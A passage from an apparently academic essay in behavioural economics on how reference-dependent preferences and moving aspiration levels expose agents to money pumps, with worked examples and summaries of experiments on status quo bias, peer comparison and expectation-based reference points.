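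| | With a single exploiter | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Initial endowment | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single exploiter makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, each just good enough for the consumer to accept. On day 1, he evens out her consumption over the next two days and keeps about 0.17 units for himself. On day 2, he undoes the change and keeps another 0.16. She ends with less on every day than she had at the start. When traders compete, each must offer terms that rivals cannot improve on. She still changes her mind and trades in a circle, but she loses nothing by doing so. A sophisticated consumer would be safe even from the single exploiter, because she would foresee the trade on day 2 when judging the offer on day 1.

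The theorem assumes time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of one day's consumption does not depend on what the consumer had on other days. It therefore does not directly cover a reference point that follows earlier holdings. Competition should still help the tea and coffee trader, since rivals would undercut any dealer who charged much more for a swap than it cost to arrange. But a naive trader could keep paying that cost round after round. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that with transaction costs, such losing sequences are plausible only when agents misjudge their own future behaviour.

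Even a consumer who avoids a sure loss can end up worse off by her own preferences. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and competitive trading leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has pumped her. But she would have done better to keep her original endowment, both by the day 1 formula and by her preferences on days 2 and 3.

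Competition also gives firms little reason to teach their customers. Suppose a bank account costs $100 to provide, and half of a bank's customers unwittingly pay $40 in extra fees that cost the bank nothing to impose. Competition pushes the price of the account down to $80. An informed customer can avoid the fees with $5 worth of effort, for a total of $85. A rival that explains the fees and charges $100 without them will not win her business, because she is better off staying. Laibson calls this the curse of education.

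### The costs of attachment

Someone who clings to what he has will miss good trades. Knetsch's figures suggest that around four in ten owners kept an item they would not have picked in a free choice. Their loss may have been small, since many probably cared little which item they got. The same reluctance could cause a much larger loss with a job or a pension plan.

Attachment also lets anyone who can change an agent's reference point without a trade raise what the agent will pay, for example through a free trial. The mug buyer described above would pay at most $3 for a mug it had never owned. If a seller lends the buyer the mug for a week and the buyer comes to think of it as its own, handing it back will feel like a loss of 12, so the buyer will pay up to $6 to keep it.

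So far the agent has only paid more than it would have before the trial. If the seller can move the reference point back again, the result can be a money pump. Suppose losing the mug now counts three times as much as gaining it, while losing a dollar still counts twice as much as gaining one. After the trial, the agent will pay up to $9 to keep the mug. Later, the seller persuades it to think of the mug as already gone, then offers a choice between the mug and slightly more than $6. Keeping the mug now counts as a gain of 6, so the agent takes the cash. The agent ends up without the mug, as it started, but almost $3 poorer. If both losses counted double, the seller could only break even, because the agent would pay at most $6 to keep the mug and accept no less than $6 to give it up.

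Apesteguia and Ballester point out that someone with status quo bias can avoid cycles and still be easy to manipulate, because their final choice depends on the starting point. A well-meaning employer can use this to steer staff towards a better pension by making it the default. In their model, if the starting point never affects where an agent ends up, a single fixed ranking explains all its choices, so it has no status quo bias.

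## Aspiration levels that follow one's own past results

One generous payment can make an agent dissatisfied with terms it used to accept, and one bad result can make it content with worse terms. An exploiter who pays the agent regularly can cause both. The exploiter's gain depends on the rule that adjusts the aspiration level to past results, and some of these rules lead the agent to better choices over time.

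### Rules for adjusting the level

Simon tied the level to the ease of search. Let a be the current level, n the number of offers the agent saw before a satisfactory one arrived, and N the number it regards as normal. A simple version of the rule is then:

new level = a + c(N − n)

Here c sets how far the level moves for each offer. A house dealer might expect the first good bid to be the fifth, and move the level by $200 for each bid sooner or later than that. If the second bid is good, the dealer's level rises by $600. If the first good bid is the tenth, it falls by $1,000. Someone who wants a house cheaply could therefore lower the dealer's level by arranging a series of very low bids, which cost nothing to make.

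In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March made a firm's new goal a weighted average of its old goal, its own latest result and the results of comparable firms. Leaving out the other firms gives:

aₜ₊₁ = λaₜ + (1 − λ)xₜ

Here xₜ is the latest result and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old level. With λ = ½, the latest result has weight 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. Under this rule, a very low offer changes the aspiration level only if the agent accepts it, so an exploiter has to change what the agent receives.

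Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory, published in 1998, covers agents that have several goals and no common scale for adding them up. The agent has a separate aspiration level for each goal and changes one level at a time, by one step. If no available option meets all the levels, the agent lowers the level for one goal, called the retreat variable. If some option does meet them all, the agent raises the level for the most urgent goal it can raise while some option still meets every level. It stops when it can't raise any level this way.

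The agent's final aspiration levels can depend on its starting levels. Suppose three jobs offer pay and free time in the amounts (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), with pay as the more urgent goal and free time as the retreat variable. An agent that starts with levels of (0, 0) raises its level for pay to 3, then its level for free time to 1, and takes the first job. An agent that starts at (2, 2) can raise neither level and stays there. Now suppose an employer temporarily withdraws every job except (3, 1). The second agent lowers its level for free time to 1, finds that it can raise its level for pay to 3, and takes the remaining job. When the other two jobs return, it has no reason to move back, so the temporary withdrawal has permanently changed which job it accepts.

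### How the moving level changes risk-taking

March's 1988 paper, *Variable Risk Preferences and Adaptive Aspirations*, models a decision maker whose aspiration level follows past results and who takes more risk below that level than above it. Someone whose income has just risen to a given amount may therefore be more cautious than someone whose income has just fallen to the same amount.

The difference fades as the level adjusts, at a speed that depends on λ. If pay falls permanently from 10 to 6, the level starts 4 above the new pay. With λ = ½, this gap halves every period and is below 0.01 after ten periods. With λ = 0.9, the gap is still about 1.4 after ten periods, so someone who adjusts slowly spends much longer in the range where gambling appeals.

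DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, derive the same pattern from the threshold rule. Their agent is not quite sure what its target is. It treats the target as a random quantity with mean ν, its reference point, and standard deviation s, and chooses the lottery most likely to reach it. If the target and the lottery are both normally distributed, and the lottery has mean m and standard deviation σ, their formula implies that the agent values the lottery as highly as a sure sum of

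ν + (m − ν) × s/√(σ² + s²)

If a lottery has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the target has a standard deviation of 3, the fraction is 3/5. The agent values the lottery at 12, above its mean, when ν is 15, but at only 7.50 when ν is 3.75.

In the pump with the $50 lottery ticket, the fall in the level was an assumption, but here poor results can cause it. Suppose the agent has done well, has a reference point of 15 and pays 12 for the lottery. Before the draw it has two periods without income, and averaging with λ = ½ lowers the reference point to 7.50 and then to 3.75. It now sells the lottery back for 7.50, a loss of 4.50 that doesn't depend on the draw. The exploiter can wait for such periods without having to cause them. If income stays high instead, the agent keeps a lottery for which it paid 2 more than the average payoff.

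Experiments partly support March's assumption. In the first of four randomised studies in *Aspirations or survival*, people focused on their aspiration level chose the risky option more often when below it than when above it. The paper proposes that attention also shifts to a second reference point, the survival point. Zeijen et al. (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, describe this point as a minimum that agents will not accept falling below. Someone close to ruin may therefore become cautious when the threshold rule predicts a gamble, although some losing gamblers do take long shots to break even.

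The aspiration level may also lose its influence during a series of choices. *Aspirations as reference points* reports an experiment in which 172 people stated an aspiration level and then made six risky choices in a row. The aspiration level was their main reference point early on, but their starting wealth later replaced it. An exploiter who has paid to raise someone's aspirations may therefore have only a few trades in which to profit.

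### A bonus followed by a squeeze

Suppose an agent has a normal deal that pays a sure 10 per period and an aspiration level of 10. After each period, the new level is the average of the old level and the last payoff. The agent follows the threshold rule when it compares options, and when offers come one at a time it accepts the first that is certain to reach its level. The exploiter pays a single bonus and then changes the terms:

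| Stage | Level before | Offer | Payoff | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deal | 10 | sure 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bonus | 10 | sure 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Gamble, won | 12 | even chance of 12 or 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Gamble, lost | 12 | even chance of 12 or 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Squeeze | 6 | sure 6 | 6 | 6 |

With its level at 12, the agent prefers the gamble to the normal deal, because the deal's 10 is certain to fall short and the gamble succeeds half the time. If the agent wins, its level stays at 12 and it gambles again. If it loses, its level falls to 6, and it then accepts a first offer of 6 in every later period. In either case, the exploiter pays an average of 6 per period instead of 10. The bonus cost 4 more than the normal deal, so the exploiter recovers that extra 4 in one period on average.

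After the bonus and ten further periods, the agent has received 74 on average, against 110 under the normal deal. The shortfall is not certain, because an agent that wins every gamble gains 2 per period over the normal deal and keeps the extra 4 from the bonus. After those ten periods, the agent has a 1 in 256 chance of being ahead and the same chance of being level. If the dealings never end, the agent will eventually lose a gamble with probability 1, and from then on it forgoes 4 in every period, but there is no date by which it is certain to be behind. The agent never holds less money than it began with. It loses by comparison with the normal deal, which counts as something it started with only if it had a right to keep receiving it.

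The example therefore shows that the agent loses money on average and that its standards stay lower, but they stay lower only because the exploiter controls which offer comes first. If the agent at level 6 could compare the sure 6 with the normal deal of 10, both offers would meet its level, and it would take the 10 as long as it broke ties in favour of more money. Its level would then recover to 8, 9 and 9.50. Similarly, an employee who hears of other jobs only by leaving the present one is worse off than one who sees all the vacancies at once.

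Much of the loss comes from the threshold rule. At a level of 12, the agent would give up a sure 10 even for a one-in-a-hundred chance of 12, which is worth 0.12 on average. Few people would accept that, so an exploiter would have to offer them better odds. But in this example the rule causes no loss until the level moves. An agent with its level fixed at 10 takes the bonus, refuses the gamble, refuses the 6, and finishes 4 ahead. An agent with its level fixed at 12, however, would gamble in every period.

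Slower adjustment keeps the agent's aspiration level steadier but does less to protect its money. With λ = 0.9, the bonus raises the level only to 10.40, yet the agent will still exchange a sure 10 for an even chance of 10.40 or nothing, which is worth 5.20. A loss then cuts the level to 9.36, so the exploiter can save only 0.64 per period on later offers. Waiting doesn't fully remove the gamble's attraction either. If the agent returns to the normal deal after the bonus, its level falls towards 10 without reaching it, and a strict threshold rule treats even a tiny shortfall as failure. An agent that ignored differences of a few pennies would soon refuse the gamble.

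### When adjustment leads to the best choice

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, show that a moving aspiration level can also guide an agent to the best available option. Their agent chooses again and again from the same finite list without knowing what each option pays. Every option has a fixed distribution of payoffs with a finite mean and variance, and each draw is independent of what went before. If H is the current aspiration level, the agent gives each option the score

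U = the sum of (x − H) over every payoff x the option has produced so far

and picks the option with the highest score. An untried option scores zero. While some familiar option has a positive score, the agent is satisfied and tries nothing new. Once every option it has tried scores below zero, it tries another. Because the score is a sum, a disappointing option scores lower with each further disappointment, which pushes the agent to rotate among the options when none is satisfactory.

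The adjustment rule has two properties. It is realistic in that the level moves towards the best average payoff that any option has achieved so far:

Hₜ = αHₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)Xₜ

Here Xₜ is that best average and α lies between 0 and 1. The rule is also ambitious, meaning either that the initial level is very high or that the agent occasionally sets its level a fixed amount h above the best average. These ambitious periods must never stop, but their share of all periods must tend to zero, as it would if they fell in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

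Suppose one option always pays 6, another always pays 10, and the agent's aspiration level starts at 5. If a merely realistic agent tries the first option first, it never switches, because its level rises towards 6 without passing it. If an ambitious period lifts the level to 7, the first option becomes unsatisfactory, so the agent tries the second, and its level then moves towards 10. Ambition alone would also fail, because with a level stuck at 1,000, payoffs of 6 and 10 would look almost equally bad and the agent would choose the two options about equally often.

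Gilboa and Schmeidler's guarantee is stronger for an agent that is repeatedly ambitious. Whatever its initial aspiration level and the payoff distributions, the share of periods in which it chooses an option with the highest expected payoff tends to 1, with probability 1. If the agent only starts with a high level, the probability of the same outcome can be brought as close to 1 as one likes by raising that level, but how high it must be depends on the distributions, which the agent does not know.

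This rule would also protect the agent from the squeeze, because the level follows the best average on record rather than the last payoff. An agent that has long received 10 from the normal deal may try the gamble after a bonus, but a payoff of 0 lowers only the gamble's average and leaves the normal deal's average at 10. The agent's level never falls below 10, so an offer of 6 never becomes satisfactory.

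However, the theorem does not generally protect the agent from an exploiter. It assumes a fixed list of options whose payoffs do not depend on what the agent does, whereas an exploiter can change the offers after every choice. It also concerns the long-run share of good choices, which does not limit how much the agent can lose in total while experimenting.

The result also does not extend easily to options that resemble one another, where an agent can learn about one option from experience with another. A shopkeeper who has tried a price of $20, for example, has some idea of what would happen at $20.01. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* shows that the similar result Gilboa and Schmeidler expected in such cases does not hold in general. With concave similarity functions, the agent ends up choosing only options at the ends of the range. Restoring the result takes a differently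 shaped similarity function and a modified adjustment rule.

### Satisficer or maximiser

Gilboa and Schmeidler say that their agent learns to be an expected-utility maximiser. That fairly describes its long-run choices, but it still chooses by comparing past payoffs with an aspiration level. It needs no probabilities or prior beliefs about what the options pay. However, this agent must keep becoming dissatisfied for ever, while Simon's satisficer can stop searching once it has found something good enough. It must also keep track of the best average payoff, which is much of what a maximiser would want to know.

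In DellaVigna and LiCalzi's model, an agent repeatedly chooses from the same finite set of lotteries, all with symmetric distributions. Its reference point is the average of its past payoffs. In the long run it chooses the lottery with the highest expected value, while still using the threshold rule.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between a steady lottery with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and a volatile one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. If both are normal and the agent knows its target exactly, it picks the lottery whose mean lies the most standard deviations above the target, or the fewest below it. With a target of 4, it picks the steady lottery, whose mean is 4 standard deviations above the target, compared with 1.2 for the volatile one. The steady lottery's payoffs then raise the target towards 8, but the volatile lottery is more likely to reach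 any target above 7.50. The agent therefore switches once the target passes 7.50, and it keeps choosing the volatile lottery as the target rises towards 10.

DellaVigna and LiCalzi stress that the agent learns to make risk-neutral choices without becoming risk-neutral. An exploiter could reveal the difference by adding a new option to the menu. For example, once its target has settled at 10, the agent would turn down a sure 9.90 for an even chance of 10 or nothing. The agent is a satisficer whose choices match a maximiser's as long as the menu stays the same.

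Even with a fixed menu, whether the agent learns to maximize expected value depends on its rule for choosing. DellaVigna and LiCalzi contrast their model with one by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, in which the agent becomes more likely to repeat a choice if the last payoff met its target and less likely if it didn't. The target also follows experience in Börgers and Sarin's model, but the agent usually fails to settle on the option with the highest expected value.

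### When adjustment sustains cooperation

A moving level can also help two agents who affect each other's payoffs. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player repeats its last action if the payoff reached its aspiration level, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Levels move towards recent payoffs and occasionally receive a small random shock. If levels adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

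Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator it exploits gets 0. Two cooperating players with aspiration levels near 3 are satisfied. If a shock lifts one player's level to 3.50, that player may defect, and the other, now getting 0, soon defects too. Both then get 1, well below their levels, so they keep switching until they happen to cooperate at the same time, which is the only outcome that satisfies both. Their levels must adjust slowly enough to stay near 3 in the meantime, because if they quickly fell to 1, mutual defection would satisfy both players.

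Cooperation is less secure when levels stay fixed during play. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998), in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, require each player's level to equal that player's long-run average payoff and find that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Moving levels do not guarantee widespread cooperation either. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999) studies a large population in which the share of cooperators always settles below half.

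The best speed of adjustment also depends on the game and the partner. Kim (1999), in *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games*, considers games in which the same outcome is best for both players. Two satisficers are sure to reach it in the long run if their aspiration levels start close enough to the best payoff and adjust slowly enough. Roy, in *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate*, pairs a satisficer with an optimiser who looks only at the current round. The two coordinate on the better outcome most of the time if the satisficer's level adjusts fast enough and the optimiser sometimes makes small mistakes.

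Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma always defects. The other player, a satisficer, gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so while its aspiration level is above 1, neither action satisfies it and it keeps switching. The defector collects 4 each time the satisficer cooperates. This continues until the satisficer's aspiration level has fallen to 1 and it settles on defection. Slow adjustment therefore helps two satisficers return to cooperation, but it also gives a constant defector longer to profit.

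## Aspiration levels that follow what rivals achieve

An exploiter can move an aspiration level that follows a rival's results by giving the agent a report about the rival. If the level follows the agent's own past results, the exploiter usually has to change what the agent receives, for example by paying a bonus. With reports, the exploiter can raise the level, trade with the agent, lower the level and trade again before any gamble pays out. The agent's loss can then be certain, whereas it was only likely in the example of the bonus and the squeeze.

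### A certain loss from two reports

Suppose an agent follows the threshold rule and sets its aspiration level to its rival's latest reported earnings. It holds a sure 10 and judges its result after fees. The exploiter reports that the rival has earned 12 and offers, for a fee of 0.25, to swap the sure 10 for an even chance of 14 or nothing. The agent accepts because the sure 10 is below 12, while the gamble gives 13.75 after the fee half the time.

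Before the draw, the exploiter corrects the report to 9 and offers to swap back for another 0.25. The agent would then have 9.50 for certain, which reaches the new level, while the gamble reaches it only half the time. The agent accepts, so it has its sure 10 back but has paid 0.50 in fees.

A second round with the same reports leaves the agent with 9. In a third round it buys the gamble again but refuses to return, because a sixth fee would leave it with 8.50, below its level of 9. So it will finish with either 12.75 or a loss of 1.25. The exploiter is now 4.25 ahead on average, since it has collected 1.25 in fees and owes a gamble worth 7 instead of a sure 10. But its profit is no longer certain, because if the agent wins, the exploiter is 2.75 worse off than if it had never traded.

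To keep the profit certain, the exploiter has to lower its reports:

| Round | High report | Low report | What the agent has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 11.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

The high report has to fall from the fifth round onward, because by then the fees would reduce a win to 11.75. If both reports keep falling, the agent has nothing left after 20 rounds.

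The exploiter doesn't need so many rounds. The agent returns to the sure sum only if what remains of it is at least the latest report, so its certain loss is at most 10 minus the lowest report it believes. With reports of 12 and 5, the exploiter could charge 2 for the first swap and 3 for the second, taking 5 in a single round.

### Belief, foresight and the offer to swap back

The pump works only if the agent thinks each report is more likely true than false. Suppose that after the report of 12, the agent thinks there is a probability q that the rival really earned 9. The sure 10 then reaches the aspiration level with probability q, while the gamble reaches it with probability ½ whichever figure is right, so the agent buys the gamble only if q is below ½. After the correction, it swaps back only if it thinks 9 is more likely than 12. An agent that has noticed the pattern and gives the next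 high report at most an even chance of being true will not buy the gamble again.

If the reports are false, the pump is weak evidence against the agent's preferences, because a liar can also take money from someone whose preferences never change. For example, a collector might pay $100 for a painting he believes is genuine, then sell it back for $60 when the dealer says it is a copy.

But a rival's actual results can also rise and fall. Suppose a fund manager's competitor is up 12 per cent for the year in June and up 9 per cent in September. An exploiter then only has to pass on the true figures and time its offers to match. A naive manager buys the gamble in June and pays to get out of it in September, even if he knows that the competitor's returns swing, because he does not foresee how his own preferences will respond. A sophisticated agent that breaks ties in favour of more money would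 foresee the swap back and keep its 10, as it kept its $50 when offered the lottery ticket. This version of the pump needs no deception, so it is better evidence about the agent's preferences.

The agent is certain to lose only if someone offers the swap back before the draw. Otherwise, it has paid 0.25 to exchange 10 for a gamble worth 7 on average, and it still comes out 3.75 ahead half the time.

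### Reports that are news about what is achievable

In the pump, the agent knows the gamble's odds, so it learns nothing about its own options from the rival's result. Outside the pump, a rival's result is often useful evidence about what an agent can get. If an identical house next door has just sold for 12, it may be sensible for a seller to turn down 10 and wait for a better bid. The sale is a reason to look for a buyer at 12, but it doesn't improve the odds of an unrelated gamble.

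News about the gamble can produce the same trades without a moving threshold. Suppose an agent wants only the highest average payoff and does not know the odds. A report on people who took the gamble suggests that 80 per cent of them won, which would make it worth 11.20, so the agent pays 0.25 to swap its sure 10 for it. A fuller report puts the figure at 50 per cent, which makes the gamble worth 7, so the agent pays 0.25 to swap back. It too has lost 0.50 for certain. Yet each swap was reasonable on the evidence at the time, and if the reports were honest, the agent had no reason to expect that it would reverse the first swap. The trades alone therefore do not show that an agent's standard has moved, because one would also have to know whether the reports changed its estimate of what its options would pay.

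### Experiments on peers' earnings

In *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking*, Schwerter (2013) tested whether learning someone else's pay changes how much risk people take. Two men came to each session, and a coin toss made one the decision maker and the other his peer. The peer received a fixed 8 euros in one version and 2 euros in the other. After learning this amount, the decision maker chose one of 101 lotteries, each of which paid 16.50 − 13.50q euros with probability q and nothing otherwise. For example, he could take 3 euros for certain or a 50% chance of 9.75 euros.

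The 34 men with the better-paid peer chose an average winning probability of 62.9 per cent, against 72.7 per cent for the 33 men with the worse-paid peer. Those with the better-paid peer took more risk, as the threshold rule predicts, but the men did not follow the rule strictly. Under the rule, a man with an aspiration level of 2 euros would choose the certain 3 euros, but the average choice of the men with the worse-paid peer was far from certain. A man with a level of 8 euros would choose a 62 per cent chance of 8.13 euros, which only two men did.

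The extra risk did not cost the men money on average. The lottery with the highest average payoff has a 61 per cent chance of winning, and the men with the better-paid peer chose lotteries closer to it on average. A lottery at their group's average winning probability pays about 5.04 euros on average, compared with 4.86 euros for the other group. To profit, an exploiter would need people to accept worse odds than these.

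To check whether merely seeing a number had caused the difference, Schwerter ran the experiment with another 62 men and no peer. Each man learned what he would have received if the coin had landed the other way. The gap shrank to 1.8 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The working paper attributed the effect to loss aversion relative to the peer. The later journal version, also called *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking*, reports an effect in the same direction and finds that diminishing sensitivity seems to matter. In an online experiment, Kirchler and Kirchler also found that people were less risk-averse after seeing a high-earning peer.

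Linde and Sonnemans (2011), in *Social comparison and risky choices*, found the opposite. Their 126 participants first played a pricing game in pairs and saw a photograph of their partner, to make the comparison matter. They then chose between safer and riskier lotteries. In one case, the riskier lottery paid 22.40 euros with a 67 per cent chance and 4.70 otherwise, while the safer one paid 19.30 or 11.20 with the same odds. The partner's pay was either 22.40 euros, the most the participant could win, or 4.70 euros, the least.

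Under the threshold rule, a participant whose partner gets 22.40 should take the riskier lottery, since only that one can match it. If the partner gets 4.70, both lotteries are sure to match it, so the rule favours neither. Yet participants chose the safer lottery more often when the partner earned more. Of 1,260 comparisons, participants made the same choice in both situations in 74.4 per cent, were more cautious with the better-paid partner in 16.1 per cent, and were less cautious in 9.5 per cent.

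Linde and Sonnemans suggest that the value people attach to money may be concave below a peer's pay as well as above it, which would make people averse to risk even when they are behind. The designs might also matter, because Schwerter's decision makers could overtake the better-paid peer by winning, while Linde and Sonnemans's participants could at best draw level. The pump resembles Schwerter's design, since its prize of 14 is higher than the rival's 12.

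A pump could in principle work on either kind of person. If someone reliably plays safe when a peer earns more and gambles when the peer earns less, the exploiter can send the same reports in the opposite order. But three-quarters of the comparisons showed no reversal, and some of the reversals probably reflect inattention. Participants also didn't have to pay to change lotteries, so the experiment doesn't show that the reversals were strong enough for a pump to exploit.

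People may also use other standards. In Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues' *Reference Point Formation*, the most common reference point was the status quo, followed by the experimenter's stated expectation of participants' earnings and then the average earnings that peers expected.

Investment professionals seem to respond more to rivals than students do. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, had 252 professionals divide money between a safe and a risky asset over eight periods. Some also saw an anonymous ranking of their results that had no effect on pay. Those who were behind took significantly more risk than comparable professionals who saw no ranking. Students did not respond to the unpaid ranking, although both groups took more risk when they were behind and rank determined pay. Someone who sells risky investments might therefore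 profit from showing a fund manager a league table, even if the table is accurate.

### When rivals chase one another

Rivals may also be adjusting to what others earn. Dixon's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2000) models an economy of many separate markets, each with two firms. Every firm aspires to at least the average profit in the whole economy, because investors will not tolerate less for long. A firm keeps its strategy if it earns at least this much and experiments if it earns less.

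Suppose each market is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperating firms earn 2 each, two defecting firms earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other firm earns nothing. Cooperating here means keeping prices high. If a third of markets start in each state and a dissatisfied firm chooses its next strategy by tossing a coin, the economy develops as follows:

| Period | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average profit |
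|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 42% | 33% | 25% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 48% | 29% | 23% | 1.63 |

Cooperating firms earn 2, which is never below the average, so they keep cooperating. Two defectors earn less than the average, so both experiment, and a quarter of such pairs end up cooperating. A lone defector is satisfied, but the firm it exploits is not and soon tries something else. The share of cooperating markets can therefore only grow, and in the long run it reaches 100 per cent. Aiming for the average thus raises these firms' profits at their customers' expense. Dixon proves that cooperation takes over in a wide class of games, provided that some markets cooperate at some point and that firms can reach the highest joint profit while earning equal profits.

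The result fails if firms aspire to more than each earns when both cooperate. If every firm wants 3, the profit of the most profitable firms, even cooperators are dissatisfied, and only lone defectors are satisfied. With the same coin tosses, the shares of markets settle at one in eight with both firms cooperating, half with a lone defector and three in eight with both defecting. Average profit is then 1.375 instead of 2, and firms never stop switching. Convincing the firms that the average was 2.50 would have the same effect, so a large customer could break up their high prices with a false report. The firms would earn less than before, though no single firm would face a certain loss.

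The result also does not carry over easily to unequal firms. If one firm in each market is less efficient and earns 1.50 from cooperation while the other earns 2, the average under full cooperation is 1.75, so the less efficient firms remain dissatisfied and keep experimenting unless they accept a lower standard.

It also matters whom a firm compares itself with. Dixon contrasts his model with Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1997 model, in which firms imitate the most successful competitor in their own market. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. If each produces 0.25, the price is 0.50 and each earns 0.125. If one firm raises its output to 0.30, it earns 0.135 while its rival's profit falls to 0.1125, so the rival copies it and both then earn 0.12. Each further increase puts one firm ahead until the other copies it, and this continues until the price and both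 profits reach zero. In Dixon's economy, the firms would try something else once their profits fell below the average elsewhere.

In *Learning to collude*, Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006) tested the idea in ten laboratory sessions with nine or ten students each. Every "day", each student chose one of six rules for setting output and traded against everyone else in the session, then saw their own profit and the group's average. In theory, daily profit would be 648 if the students colluded and 576 in the standard competitive equilibrium. In seven sessions, average profit over the last five days was closer to 648 than to 576.

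It is less clear that aspirations caused the collusion. For 17 students in two sessions, Dixon and colleagues compared how often each student changed rules when profit was rising but below average with how often they did so when it was falling but above average. Most changed more often in the first case, as the model predicts. But by the published figures, this was true of seven of the eight students examined in the session that stayed competitive, and only five of the nine in the session that became collusive.

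## Reference points set by expectations

A reference point can also depend on what an agent expects. A seller may then be able to move it before any trade just by announcing prices, even if the announcement is true. Foresight protected agents against many of the earlier pumps, but here an agent can foresee everything and still make a purchase it would have preferred to rule out.

### Kőszegi and Rabin's model

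In the standard model, from Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), a person's reference point is what they recently expected. The model uses recent expectations rather than current ones because preferences lag behind beliefs. Someone who learns that a long-expected $100 isn't coming believes it at once, but still feels a loss five minutes later.

Utility has two parts. Consumption utility is the ordinary value of what the agent gets. Gain-loss utility compares that value with what the agent expected, separately for money and for each good:

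u(c, r) = m(c) + the sum over all goods of μ(mₖ(cₖ) − mₖ(rₖ))

Here c is what the agent gets, r is what it expected, and m(c) is the sum of the values mₖ of the separate goods, including money. In the simplest version, which leaves out diminishing sensitivity, μ gives a gain of x the value ηx and a loss of x the value −ηλx, where η is the weight on gains and losses and λ, which is above 1, is the loss-aversion factor.

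With η = 1 and λ = 3, unexpectedly gaining a $10 item adds 20 to utility, 10 for the item and 10 for the gain. Unexpectedly losing it subtracts 40. An agent that was unsure what to expect compares the outcome with each possibility, weighted by probability. If an agent expected an even chance of $100 or nothing and receives $50, it feels half of a $50 gain and half of a $50 loss. Its gain-loss utility is therefore 25 − 75 = −50.

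Kőszegi and Rabin also require expectations to match behaviour. A plan is a personal equilibrium if an agent that expects to follow it will then want to follow it. An agent that correctly predicts its own behaviour cannot expect to follow any other plan. If several plans qualify, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility, called the preferred personal equilibrium.

### Buying at a known price

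Suppose a pair of shoes is worth m dollars to a shopper and costs p. Her choice depends on what she expected to do:

| Expectation | Utility if she buys | Utility if she doesn't | She buys if |
|---|---|---|---|
| To buy | m − p | p − 3m | p is at most 2m |
| Not to buy | 2m − 4p | 0 | p is at most m/2 |

If she expected to buy, going home without the shoes is a loss of m, and the money she keeps is a gain of p. If she expected not to buy, the shoes are a gain and the price is a loss. For shoes worth $100, she will pay up to $200 in the first case and at most $50 in the second. At any price in between, she does whatever she expected to do.

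The two plans are not equally good for her, though. When she knows the price and does what she expected, she has no gains or losses, so buying is worth m − p and not buying is worth 0. Her preferred plan is therefore to buy only if the price is m or less.

Anyone who could set her expectations could run a money pump using plans other than her preferred one. Suppose a dealer gets her to expect to buy the shoes for $150, and she does. Later he gets her to expect to sell them back for $60. Selling is worth 60 to her. Keeping the shoes is worth only 20, which is 100 for the shoes plus 100 for gaining them unexpectedly, minus 180 for losing the $60 she had counted on. She sells, and is $90 poorer. She is safe if she always settles on her preferred plan, because she then never buys above $100 or sells below it.

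It is less clear that people would arrive at that plan. In the *Web Appendix for "Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans"*, Kőszegi and Rabin admit that people are unlikely to hold correct beliefs about all future contingencies from birth, and they modify the model to study what happens when people start with other beliefs.

Kőszegi and Rabin prove that if an agent does reach its preferred plan, and there is no uncertainty about the options or their outcomes, it chooses the option with the highest consumption utility, as it would without a reference point. An agent that expects the best option has no reason to switch, since any other option has losses at least as large as its gains, and losses weigh more. The best option is also better than every other plan beforehand, since a certain outcome that the agent expected has a gain-loss utility of zero, while any gamble has a negative one.

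Consumption utility is a fixed ranking, so nobody can lead such an agent in a circle with riskless offers that it knows about in advance. But the proof rules out diminishing sensitivity, which made the tea and coffee cycle possible. The agent with five units each of six goods, for example, would give up all five units of one good for one more of each of the others. If a unit of every good is equally valuable, the swap leaves consumption utility unchanged, but with square-root gains and losses, the swap's gain-loss utility is about 0.53. The agent therefore cannot credibly plan to keep what it has.

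### Buying at an uncertain price

Uncertainty about prices makes expectations matter even to an agent that follows its preferred plan. Suppose the shopper values the shoes at $100 and expects them to be free with probability q and too expensive to buy otherwise. If the price unexpectedly falls in between, she will pay up to 50(1 + q) dollars, which is $75 when q is 0.5 and $95 when q is 0.9. She will pay more when q is higher because the more she counted on having the shoes, the more it hurts to go without them. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect.

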